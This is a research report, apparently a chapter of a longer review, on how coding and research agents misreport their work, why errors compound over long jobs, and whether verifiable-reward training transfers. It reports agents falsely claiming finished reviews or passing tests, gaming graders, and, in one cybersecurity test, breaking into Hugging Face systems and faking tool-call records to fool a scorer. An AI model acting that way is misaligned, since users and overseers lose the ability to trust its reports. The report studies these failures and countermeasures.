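Developers encounter the same problem in everyday use. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 coding sessions recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. Of the 16,118 episodes that passed a second check, 22.6% involved an inaccurate report of the agent's own work. Typically, the agent said that a feature worked or that a test or upload had succeeded, and the developer replied that this was wrong.

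That figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often agents misreport. It leaves out false reports that the developer didn't notice or corrected without comment. It also counts honest mistakes together with overclaims. Misreports occurred in the same sessions as faulty code 1.2 times as often as expected by chance, which may be because agents sometimes believed that broken code worked. For 48% of the misreports, the cause wasn't clear from the conversation.

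Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints per message fell, but misreports made up a growing share of complaints. Part of that growth may be because the later data contain more command-line sessions. Misreports accounted for 26.7% of complaints about command-line agents, compared with 20.4% for agents in code editors. Within each type of tool, the increase in share wasn't statistically significant.

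Agents rarely corrected themselves. The conversation showed a resolution in 9.3% of all episodes, and in 91% of those the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected.

### What AI companies report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, lists cases from the company's own use of Mythos 5. In one, the model claimed to have tested its work end to end when it had not. In another, it reported a security finding from a test it hadn't run. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, says Anthropic examined 886 internal sessions and found six recurring kinds of failure. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

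Anthropic also tests whether models summarise a coding session honestly when tests have failed and features are missing. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. This large improvement didn't carry over to OverclaimBench, where Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs. One possible reason is that failed tests stand out in a session's record, while nothing there draws attention to a file the agent never opened.

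OpenAI estimated how often its new model would misbehave by simulating its work on coding tasks from OpenAI staff. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the new models go beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. The card counts overclaiming success as misbehaviour, as Smyth and colleagues note. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the highest rate on OpenAI's chart at about 0.25% of tasks.

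On OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models falsely claimed a full review in 106 of 300 runs, or 35%. This figure and OpenAI's low average can both be right, because OpenAI's sample consists of everyday requests, many of them probably short, while OverclaimBench consists entirely of long, tedious reviews. OpenAI may also have counted only clearer or more serious cases. Its average is therefore little reassurance to a user who gives an agent a long review.

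### Apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt thinks agents report unfinished work as finished because they seek "apparent success", meaning they try to appear to have done well, sometimes at the expense of doing well. He proposed this explanation in an April 2026 post for Redwood Research about misaligned AI systems.

Greenblatt found that the agents tended to skip the harder parts of large tasks, especially parts that a program couldn't easily check. Their reports gave long lists of what they had done and barely mentioned the rest. In one case, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a style of code in which operations can overlap and be interrupted. The agent wrote new versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones, and nothing could be interrupted. The existing tests passed because they ran the old code. The agent reported that it had kept the old functions for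 compatibility. When he asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't.

He blames the way AI companies grade hard-to-check tasks in training. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that work that looks complete scores 1, a false claim that the grader notices scores 0, and an honest report of partial work scores *h*. If the grader notices a false claim with probability *d*, then a false claim earns more on average when:

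1 − *d* > *h*

Suppose honest partial work scores 0.4, and a false claim of completion scores 1 if the grader misses it and 0 if the grader notices. If the grader notices 20% of false claims, they score 0.8 on average, twice as much as an honest report. The grader would have to notice more than 60% of them before honest reports scored better. A good verifier notices nearly all false claims, so the problem largely disappears on tasks that have one.

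Greenblatt suspects that agents report unfinished work as finished because of a jumble of motives and rules of thumb that happened to score well in training, combined with motivated reasoning. He doesn't think they plan to deceive people.

His account is one researcher's experience with particular models. He often ran agents for long periods without supervision on very difficult tasks, and he expects the problems to be much rarer when a person works closely with an agent on ordinary software. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less.

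He thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced by April 2027, a year after his forecast, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. Both estimates were for tasks about as hard for future models as his were for the models he used. He thought the behaviour was very likely to persist on work where experts often disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it. He also expected the easily measured forms to improve first, and Anthropic's figures for coding summaries fit that expectation, but OverclaimBench shows that newer models still overclaim on some long tasks.

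### Why agents stop early

Some rival explanations address only why agents leave work unfinished. One is that they run short of context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. If so, they should stop near the limit and finish tasks that fit comfortably within it. Greenblatt saw Opus 4.5 stop just before its 200,000-token limit. Opus 4.6 tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, though its limit is 1 million. In OverclaimBench, each task's files fit within every model's limit, yet agents skipped some files in most runs. Limited context may therefore contribute, but it isn't the whole cause.

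Training on short tasks could also teach agents to stop after roughly the amount of work they are used to, even when they are allowed to do much more. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which short training episodes had this effect. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that companies also have a financial reason to train models to use less computation. In April 2026, a director at the chipmaker AMD audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become lazy. Anthropic blamed several programming problems, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

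None of this explains the false reports, because an agent that stops early for any of these reasons could still say which files it left out. In the delegation experiment, subagents helped agents cover more files but didn't make their reports on incomplete reviews more honest.

### Why the report hides the gap

Results from OverclaimBench count against a simpler explanation, that agents are unable to keep track of their work and sincerely believe they have finished. If that were the cause, false claims should be most common when only a few files are left unread. But agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Better models should also make fewer false claims, but within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead when a review was incomplete.

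When Greenblatt asked, his agents also usually admitted that they hadn't finished. They could evidently work this out from their own records, though a pointed question may itself prompt an agent to look for gaps. Inability to recognize the failure is a more plausible explanation for false successes, because the agent may have no evidence that a repair is wrong. Agents also greatly overestimate their chances of success on coding tasks.

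Another possibility is that training taught agents to end with a confident summary, and that they now do so out of habit, without pursuing reward or approval. This is close to Greenblatt's own view, but an agent with a fixed habit should write the same summary for every reader, while one that pursues apparent success should admit gaps only to readers who can check its work.

Greenblatt's observations fit both explanations. His agents kept stopping early despite strong instructions not to, and one agreed when questioned that it had been looking for an excuse, which resembles a habit. But they also adapted their excuses to the instructions, treating a budget or any hint of hurry as a reason to stop. They took a hint from a human user more seriously than a complaint from an AI reviewer.

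There is better evidence that grading influences how models write. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of a grader increased during training and was lower in normal use. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to suppress that awareness, it communicated differently in coding tasks, though this doesn't necessarily mean its honesty changed. Smyth and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without making them correspondingly more accurate.

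The most direct support for attributing these false reports to training comes from OpenAI, which said its 2025 model o3 made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. This doesn't show that agents now seek a grader's approval. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to claim completion because it always finished its training tasks. The reward would then never have distinguished finishing a task from claiming to have finished it, and the difference would appear only on longer tasks.

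A better test would give agents the same file review and vary only what they are told about the reader. One group would be told that the reader sees only the report, and the other that the reader also sees every tool call and prefers an admitted gap to a hidden one. If the second group made far fewer false claims, the agents would be adapting to the reader, but if both groups made them equally often, habit would be the better explanation.

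### Asking, proof and inspection

The easiest countermeasure is to ask the agent whether it followed every instruction. Greenblatt found that agents usually answered honestly, but he doesn't report a success rate. The question probably has to be specific and come after the work. OverclaimBench's prompts asked agents in advance to explain how they scoped their reviews, and most incomplete reviews were still misleading.

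Automating the question worked less well. Greenblatt had agents go through a checklist before stopping, then added software that let an agent stop only after it declared the list complete, but agents sometimes declared this falsely. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good because the agent spent too long on unproductive steps. He roughly estimates that combining such prompts with separate reviewers, which can themselves be misled, solved about 80% of one part of the problem and about 50% of a related part.

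A user can also require proof for each claim. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) lists several tools for this, including one that links each claim to the supporting tool output and another that maps claims to evidence so that a person can audit a session. For a file review, a program could check each file the agent says it read against the record of tool output, much as OverclaimBench does. This would catch files the agent never opened, but it would miss files the agent opened and read only in part. Among the OverclaimBench runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half the lines.

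In training, developers can let the grader inspect the agent's record as well as its final report. This raises the chance *d* that the grader notices a false claim, even where nobody can judge the quality of the result. For example, a grader that cannot judge the advice in the memo on the invoicing system can still check whether the agent opened the fault reports that the memo says it analysed.

The record used to check an agent's work has to be one the agent can't tamper with. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the test's answers. According to Smyth and colleagues, some of the agents expected the scorer to read their records and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 records contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

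Developers can also reward honesty about failure. OpenAI reported that it reduced o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench were still misleading. Unlike a tedious task, an impossible one can't be finished however hard the agent tries. Training on long but feasible tasks, with a reward for stating exactly what remains undone, would address the problem more directly.

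## What happens to unnoticed errors over a long job?

An error that an agent doesn't notice stays in the code, the data or the plan, and more work can come to depend on it as the job goes on. Suppose an agent writes a function that assigns each purchase to a month, and the function makes mistakes for customers in Tokyo. If a test fails at that point, the agent only has to fix the function. If nothing fails, it goes on to build monthly statements, tax totals and payment reminders that all use the function, and all three are wrong.

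The same thing happens outside programming. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of a missing filter early in a data analysis. Later steps reuse the resulting table as if it were correct, so the final figures agree with each other but are wrong. In the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced to their origin, the first error was usually in a plan, a list of facts or a belief about what a web page showed.

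*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes follow one another within a single run. In software tasks, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Part of that increase may occur because errors cluster in difficult stretches of work. Without an error message to prompt them, agents caught their first mistake in about one run in seven. Software agents still solved 72% of their tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed faults they had missed. Agents working in a computer terminal had less of this feedback and solved only 19% of their tasks, although they noticed their mistakes more often.

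### Features built in stages

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested what happens when agents aren't told that their code has failed. It took 73 software features from the histories of 53 projects and split each into 2 to 10 stages, following how the developers had extended it. In one task, the agent adds a command that starts a run, then one that also waits for the run to finish, and then support for files. Ten agents received one stage at a time and built on their own earlier code. Hidden tests graded every stage, but the agents never saw the results, and nobody undid a failed stage.

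The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of features. Some drop is inevitable because a longer job has more places to fail. But agents also passed the tests of new behaviour in 70.2% of stages that followed a success and 22.6% of stages that followed a failure, which is better evidence that errors spread.

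Failures might also cluster because some features are harder than others. Wang and colleagues therefore compared agents on the same stage of the same feature and found rates of 72.6% and 29.0%. This comparison doesn't rule out differences between agents as a cause, because a weak agent is more likely to fail both stages.

The agents' records also suggest that faults carried over from earlier stages. An earlier fault contributed to 72.9% of failed later stages and was the sole cause of 47.1%. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed in 50 stages and made a repair in 34 of them, so detection was a bigger obstacle than repair. Of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage, only 14 ended with a working feature. Model judges labelled the causes and the agents' awareness. One of the researchers labelled a sample without seeing the judges'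 answers and agreed with them on awareness in 56 of 60 stages.

### Self-tests during a long job

The agents' own tests gave them little warning. Almost three quarters of stages ended with a passing self-test, but only 52.7% of those passed the hidden tests of new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. After a failed stage, only 24.5% of stages with a passing self-test passed the hidden tests.

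An agent that misunderstands a requirement can make the same mistake in its code and its tests, even when it has the information to get the requirement right. Wang and colleagues examined 60 failed stages in which the agent had tested every requirement and its tests had passed. In 34, the specification explicitly stated the behaviour that the first failing hidden test checked. In the other 26, the agent could have worked it out from the specifications or the existing code.

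Another 367 stages ended with a failing self-test. In 321 of these, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. An agent can check such a claim by running the same test on the code it started from, but it did so in only 23 cases. Some of the dismissals were probably correct, since 45.2% of stages that ended with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests.

### A two-state model of a four-stage job

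A simple model shows what these rates imply. Suppose that the chance of passing a stage depends only on whether the previous stage passed:

*p*ₖ₊₁ = 0.702 × *p*ₖ + 0.226 × (1 − *p*ₖ)

Here *p*ₖ is the chance that stage *k* passes, and *p*₁ is 62.7%. The comparison is between a job where nobody reports failures and one where somebody reports each failure and the agent repairs it before the next stage.

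| Stage | Chance of passing, failures unreported | Chance of passing at first attempt, failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 70.2% |
| 3 | 47.6% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 45.2% | 70.2% |

Without reports, an average of 1.9 of the four stages fail, and all four pass only 22% of the time. With reports, the agent makes an average of 1.3 repairs and always finishes with all four stages working.

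The second job depends on the generous assumptions that the check detects every failure, every repair works, and repaired code is as good to build on as code that was right the first time. The model also treats all later stages as equally difficult. That is roughly true of runs with no failures so far, which passed 67% to 78% of later stages with no downward trend. The first-stage rate is slightly too low for the model because a stage counts as passed only if old behaviour also keeps working, while the other two rates count only new behaviour.

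For two-stage features, the model predicts that both stages pass 44% of the time, and agents completed 44.4% of such features. For five stages it predicts 15%, but agents completed 1.5% of features with five or more. The model overestimates completion rates for long features, probably because they are harder from the start.

### Code that an agent wrote and code that nobody checked

Models extended correct agent code nearly as successfully as human code in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), which tested whether agents fail later stages because their code is hard to extend, even when it is correct. The study used 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Agents first retried each request until it passed the hidden tests. The same model then received the next request twice, once on this checked agent code and once on the developers' own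 code. Across eleven models, the success rate on agent code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher than on the developers' code, and averaged about 1 point lower.

Unnoticed failures mattered much more. The table shows how often three models failed the next request's own tests. The first column covers requests that followed a success, and the other two cover requests that followed an unnoticed failure.

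| Model | After a success | After a failure, on the developers' code | After a failure, on the agent's faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The last two columns compare the same model on the same requests, so the difference between them is the best available estimate of the harm from faulty code. The difference is 9 points for Fable 5, which could be due to chance, 15 for GPT-6 Astra, and 19 for Kimi K3. For Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, much of the increase after a failure came from harder requests.

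BOBA therefore supports FeatureArc's finding that unnoticed errors damage later work, but it suggests that the 48-point gap overstates the damage. The true effect may still be larger in FeatureArc than in BOBA, because every stage in FeatureArc extends the same feature, while only 29% of requests in BOBA use a function, class or module that the previous request introduced.

Both studies provide evidence that a cluttered conversation is not the main cause. When Cuadron and Gupta restarted an agent in a new conversation on the same faulty code, its failure rate hardly changed. In FeatureArc, success rates were only 5 or 6 percentage points lower in stages where the software had shortened the agent's earlier context than in comparable stages.

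BOBA's main result is weaker evidence that errors spread, because long jobs often fail even without this. Agents completed 95% of requests on checked code but only 51% of 20-request chains. If each request had an independent 95% chance of success, agents would complete all 20 only 36% of the time.

FeatureArc and BOBA report very different rates of agents breaking something that already worked. This happened in 3.3% of FeatureArc runs whose new behaviour worked at the end, and at some point in 23% to 43% of BOBA attempts, depending on the model. Most of the difference may come from the length of the job. About 2.5% of BOBA's individual requests broke an earlier test, and at that rate about 40% of chains of 20 requests would include at least one break.

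In one of these cases, GPT-5.6 undid its own correct work. It had added three commands to a Python library, each of which worked alone. The next request was for a way to combine them. In a new conversation, the agent saw that the commands were only one commit old and decided that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve. It rewrote them so that two no longer worked alone, though its own tests passed.

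Recovery was more common in BOBA, where 360 of 1,697 chains that broke at some point ended with every test passing. The repairs may have been easier, since a typical BOBA request changes 73 lines of code, compared with 426 for a FeatureArc stage.

### Predicting improvement while experiments fail

An agent doing research may fail to use the feedback it has. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents five AI research problems from 2025 papers, with code for existing methods but not for each paper's new one. The agents could run the official scoring script at any time. An agent using GPT-5 beat the best existing method in only 1 of 15 runs.

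In one task, an agent had to train a program to control simulated robots, using artificial experience as extra training data. In a run where the researchers had described the published idea to the agent, the component meant to generate this data never produced any, but the agent kept building on it. When scores were close to zero, the agent predicted that they would improve substantially. Later, with an average score of about 17, it judged its system to be in a strong state, although the existing method scored 3,395. The agent made each prediction after changing code or launching a new job, not after taking a measurement.

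In another run, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 waited for a training job that had crashed. The job's log had stopped changing at 12:57. The agent checked the log at least six times between 20:46 and 22:13 and noticed that the time was stuck, but decided that the output was probably delayed. An agent also made the opposite mistake when it saw empty logs, concluded that three jobs had failed and cancelled them after 52 minutes.

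Garikaparthi and colleagues also found that agents often changed several things at once or altered how they measured results, so they couldn't tell whether a change had helped. These are selected cases from 2025 models, so they don't show how common the problem is now. But GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake in Epoch AI's tests when it reported missing answers as a finding about the models.

### Where an outside check is worth most

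A check is most useful just before other work starts to depend on the result. In the two-state model, repairing a failure at stage 1 adds about 0.8 successful stages to the rest of the job (0.476 + 0.476² + 0.476³). Repairing a failure at stage 3 adds about 0.5, and repairing the last stage helps only that stage. In FeatureArc, 57% of all runs first failed at one of the first two stages and never recovered, so early checks would also have caught most of the failures.

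Even a check that gives no explanation helps. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, five models repaired between 29% and 45% of their failures in one round. After a successful repair, the next request failed about as rarely as it did on code that had passed from the start, although the repaired failures were probably the easier ones. In the four-stage model, repair rates of 30% and 45% raise the chance that every stage passes or is immediately repaired from 22% without failure reports to 37% and 46%, respectively.

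Over whole chains, a message after each failure raised average completion from 51% to 59%. It also raised, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which agents broke working code. Messages that named the failing tests helped more than messages that only reported the failure. For GPT-5.6, naming the tests raised the repair rate from 30% to 46%, about as much as repeating the failure-only message for three rounds.

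The check can still help if it is sometimes wrong. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of the correct submissions removed most of the benefit. A second model was not a good enough checker. Ten models that reviewed finished code were right only 53% of the time on average, and even Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate, approved 77% of the faulty implementations.

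Early checks don't replace a test of the whole result. In FeatureArc, a quarter of the runs that passed the final stage's tests failed the test of the complete feature. But a failure at the end doesn't show where the first mistake occurred. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long runs, the best model found it in 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs.

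These estimates all come from work that hidden tests could grade. For the memo on redesigning the invoicing system, the closest equivalent is to have a person check the count of past faults and the cost figures before the agent bases a recommendation on them. None of these studies measured how much such a check would improve the recommendation.

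## Does training on checkable problems improve work that cannot be checked?

Training on mathematics and code makes models better at some other kinds of work, but the gains are uneven and depend on the model. In small open models, mathematics training raises scores on programming tests and open-ended chat, though training on chat raises chat scores much more. No controlled study has shown that training on mathematics or code improves judgment, such as knowing which research question deserves a year of work. Such training can also make a model more confident when it is wrong.

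### How a model learns from a verifier

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards repeats a short cycle. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a verifier grades each one, and the training program adjusts the model so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the usual formula for how strongly each answer counts, leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

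*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / *s*

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, *m* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation of the rewards. *A*ᵢ is called the advantage.

Suppose the model writes four solutions to a problem whose answer is 408, and only one ends in 408. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The program then makes every word of the correct solution slightly more likely and every word of the others slightly less likely, and it caps how far one update can go. If three of the four solutions had been correct, each correct one would have received only +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73.

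If all four solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method can therefore only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally.

The cycle needs many answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 512 problems per round with 16 answers to each, so after 200 rounds a model had written about 1.6 million answers.

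### What could carry over

A model trained on checkable problems might pick up general habits, such as planning before it writes, checking its results and backtracking from dead ends. If so, training on maths should help with any task that rewards careful thought, including writing a memo on redesigning an invoicing system.

The model might instead gain knowledge, or better access to knowledge it already has. Learning only whether an answer is right or wrong gives it almost no new facts, so this would mainly help in fields close to the training problems. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, reports roughly this pattern. It describes strong transfer among mathematics, code and science, which all appear often in the text that models first learn from, and little benefit from training on abstract logic, which appears less.

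An agent might also learn persistence with tools, such as trying another command when one fails. Maths problems answered in a single reply can't teach this, so it would have to come from training in environments where the model takes many actions. An agent that learned it there should also persist in unrelated agent work.

Judgment of quality is the hardest skill to explain as a by-product of training on checkable problems, because a maths verifier never rewards a model for choosing a good question over a dull one. If judgment did transfer, a model trained on maths should do about as well on open-ended work as one trained on that work directly.

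### The same maths data, different results

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of transfer in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They examined more than 20 open models that did well at mathematics and found that many had not improved elsewhere. To find out why, they trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems, one by reinforcement learning from its own graded answers and the other by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating solutions written by a stronger model.

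Both copies became much better at mathematics, but the imitating copy got worse at programming and at following formatting instructions, and it lost nearly all of its ability to recognise made-up claims. The copy trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved all of these abilities. A likely reason is that it learned from text it had written itself and so changed less. When asked to write a resignation email, the reinforcement-learning copy departed from the base model's preferred wording in 14 places, compared with 158 for the imitating copy.

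Cheng and colleagues later ran reinforcement learning on the same maths problems, using Qwen3-14B-Base again and also Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, after maths training.

| Test | Huan: imitation, Qwen | Huan: reinforcement, Qwen | Cheng: reinforcement, Qwen | Cheng: reinforcement, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | +24.6 | +27.4 | +11.9 | +2.0 |
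| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −7.8 | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | +13.3 | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | +57.9 | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −26.9 | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| Spotting made-up claims (HaluEval) | −33.4 | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |

Most of the 54.7-point gain in planning that Huan and colleagues reported probably came from how they tested the untrained Qwen model, which may have failed to give its answers in the expected form. They measured the untrained model at 10.7%, while Cheng and colleagues measured the same model at 54.3% on the same test. After training, the two teams' scores were almost the same, at 65.4% and 66.1%.

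The two models' scores also moved in opposite directions on several tests. After maths training, Qwen's score on a test of tool use fell by 8 points, while Gemma's rose by 9. Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and improved little at mathematics, so it had less improvement to transfer to other tasks, but that doesn't explain why it got better at tool use while Qwen got worse. Results from one base model evidently don't reliably predict results from another.

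*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning on maths preserves other skills better than imitation does, but that the absolute gains outside maths are limited. Every test in the table has an answer key, so these results do not show how the training affects work that is hard to grade.

### Chat, writing and professional work

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing that. Earlier comparisons between maths training and chat training changed both the problems and the reward, but Yin and colleagues varied them separately. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 maths problems, 5,000 questions from many subjects or 5,000 chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier or from a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response without using a reference answer.

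| Training problems | Reward | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
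| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Maths training with a verifier improved chat 71% as much as chat training did on Arena-Hard, and 45% as much on AlpacaEval 2. Using more checkable problems didn't make up the difference. An existing model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, from many subjects, scored 65.0 on Arena-Hard and 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 maths problems. A model trained on only 1,000 chat requests scored slightly higher than both on AlpacaEval 2, at 34.8.

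These results count against the idea that a model trained on maths acquires judgment without further training. They may overstate the gap between chat training and maths training, though, because another language model graded the chat responses, and its preferences may resemble those of the reward model. When Yin and colleagues used a different judge, chat training still scored higher, but its lead fell from 31 points to 13 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15 to 8 on Arena-Hard. The starting model also had no training as an assistant, so part of the gain from maths training may have come from learning to give complete, orderly replies. The study tested small models on single replies and did not test agent work.

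*R2-Write* (2026) similarly compares open models with and without extended reasoning and finds that reasoning improves creative writing, but much less than it improves mathematics. Reasoning first seems to help with open-ended work when the training covers such work. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) used a reward model to train matched pairs of models on everyday requests. The versions that reasoned before replying scored 1.5 to 4 points higher on average across tests of chat, writing and knowledge.

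The closest evidence for professional work comes from training on medical tasks. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports that this training raised a model's scores by 7.4 points on finance tasks, 5.6 on legal tasks and 11.0 on consulting tasks. Skill at one kind of professional work can evidently carry over to another. The quality of the reward also mattered, since a version trained with cruder rewards gained only 1.2 points on the finance and legal tasks, compared with 6.6. These results don't show that training on maths would have the same effect.

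There is even less evidence on research judgment. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) both describe models that got better at judging research ideas, but the researchers trained them on that task, using feedback from the scientific community or the measured results of competing ideas. Some leading agents scored near chance in the TASTE study, which suggests that whatever training made them capable agents had not taught them to judge proposals well, at least by the standard of the researchers who did the labelling.

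### New ability or better odds?

Researchers also debate whether the training teaches a model to solve checkable problems it could not solve before, or only makes it more likely to find solutions that were already within its reach.

Researchers usually test this with a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, then:

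pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, the average falls from 96% to 50%, because the model would probably have solved the harder problem at least once before training but can no longer solve it.

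In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, a base model given 128 attempts solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. When the researchers checked solutions by hand, they found that lucky guesses explained little of this. Of 25 very hard problems that a base model had answered correctly at least once, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The researchers concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models.

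Later work has complicated that conclusion. When Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen 1,024 attempts per problem, maths training lowered its score on the 2024 edition of a maths contest from 90% to 83% but raised it on the 2025 edition from 77% to 83%. Each edition has only 30 problems, so each change amounts to two problems. The clearest gain was on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, where the score with 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

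In the same study, the average number of distinct methods the model used per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after, across 240 questions with 16 answers each. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16. Some of these methods may not be new to the model, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model of training, that the number of solvable problems can rise or fall just because training changes how often a model picks methods it already has.

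Models have shown clearer gains when given outside help. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary training with a verifier lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five small models. They then ran three rounds of training that added a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 problems per round, chosen near the limit of what each model could solve. This raised pass@256 to 9.8 points above the base models. The teacher's solutions gave the models a method to imitate, which training with the verifier could then reinforce.

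*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence for the reliability side. It finds that training changes which answers a model gives without changing how the model internally represents arithmetic errors.

For small open models trained only on a verifier's verdicts, most of the gains come from better odds of finding answers they could already reach. The results of Yin and colleagues fit this explanation, since a reward model that was never given a correct answer improved performance in mathematics almost as much as a verifier did. These findings don't establish a limit on the leading models, which train on far more problems. In late 2026 those models proved conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for decades, although the proofs don't show how much this kind of training contributed.

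A higher chance of success on each attempt also matters more for hard-to-check tasks than the debate suggests. Solving a problem once in 1,024 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the one good answer. A company that asks for a redesign memo has no verifier to do that, and will probably read only one draft.

### What the training costs

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else encourages guessing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that, as expected, models trained more heavily this way attempt far more factual questions. The reward also does not depend on how confident the model is, so it does not discourage confident errors, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out. *Decoupling Reasoning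 and Confidence* (2026) finds that models already overconfident about maths problems become more so during training. The confidence penalty that Damani and colleagues tested can prevent much of this.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tested how models respond when they have no tool for a task, or only an irrelevant one, and should say so. Training that improved their reasoning made them more likely to invent a tool or misuse the one they had, even when the training consisted only of maths problems. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which reviews these experiments, reports that instructions in the prompt barely helped and that further training reduced the problem only by making the models less useful.

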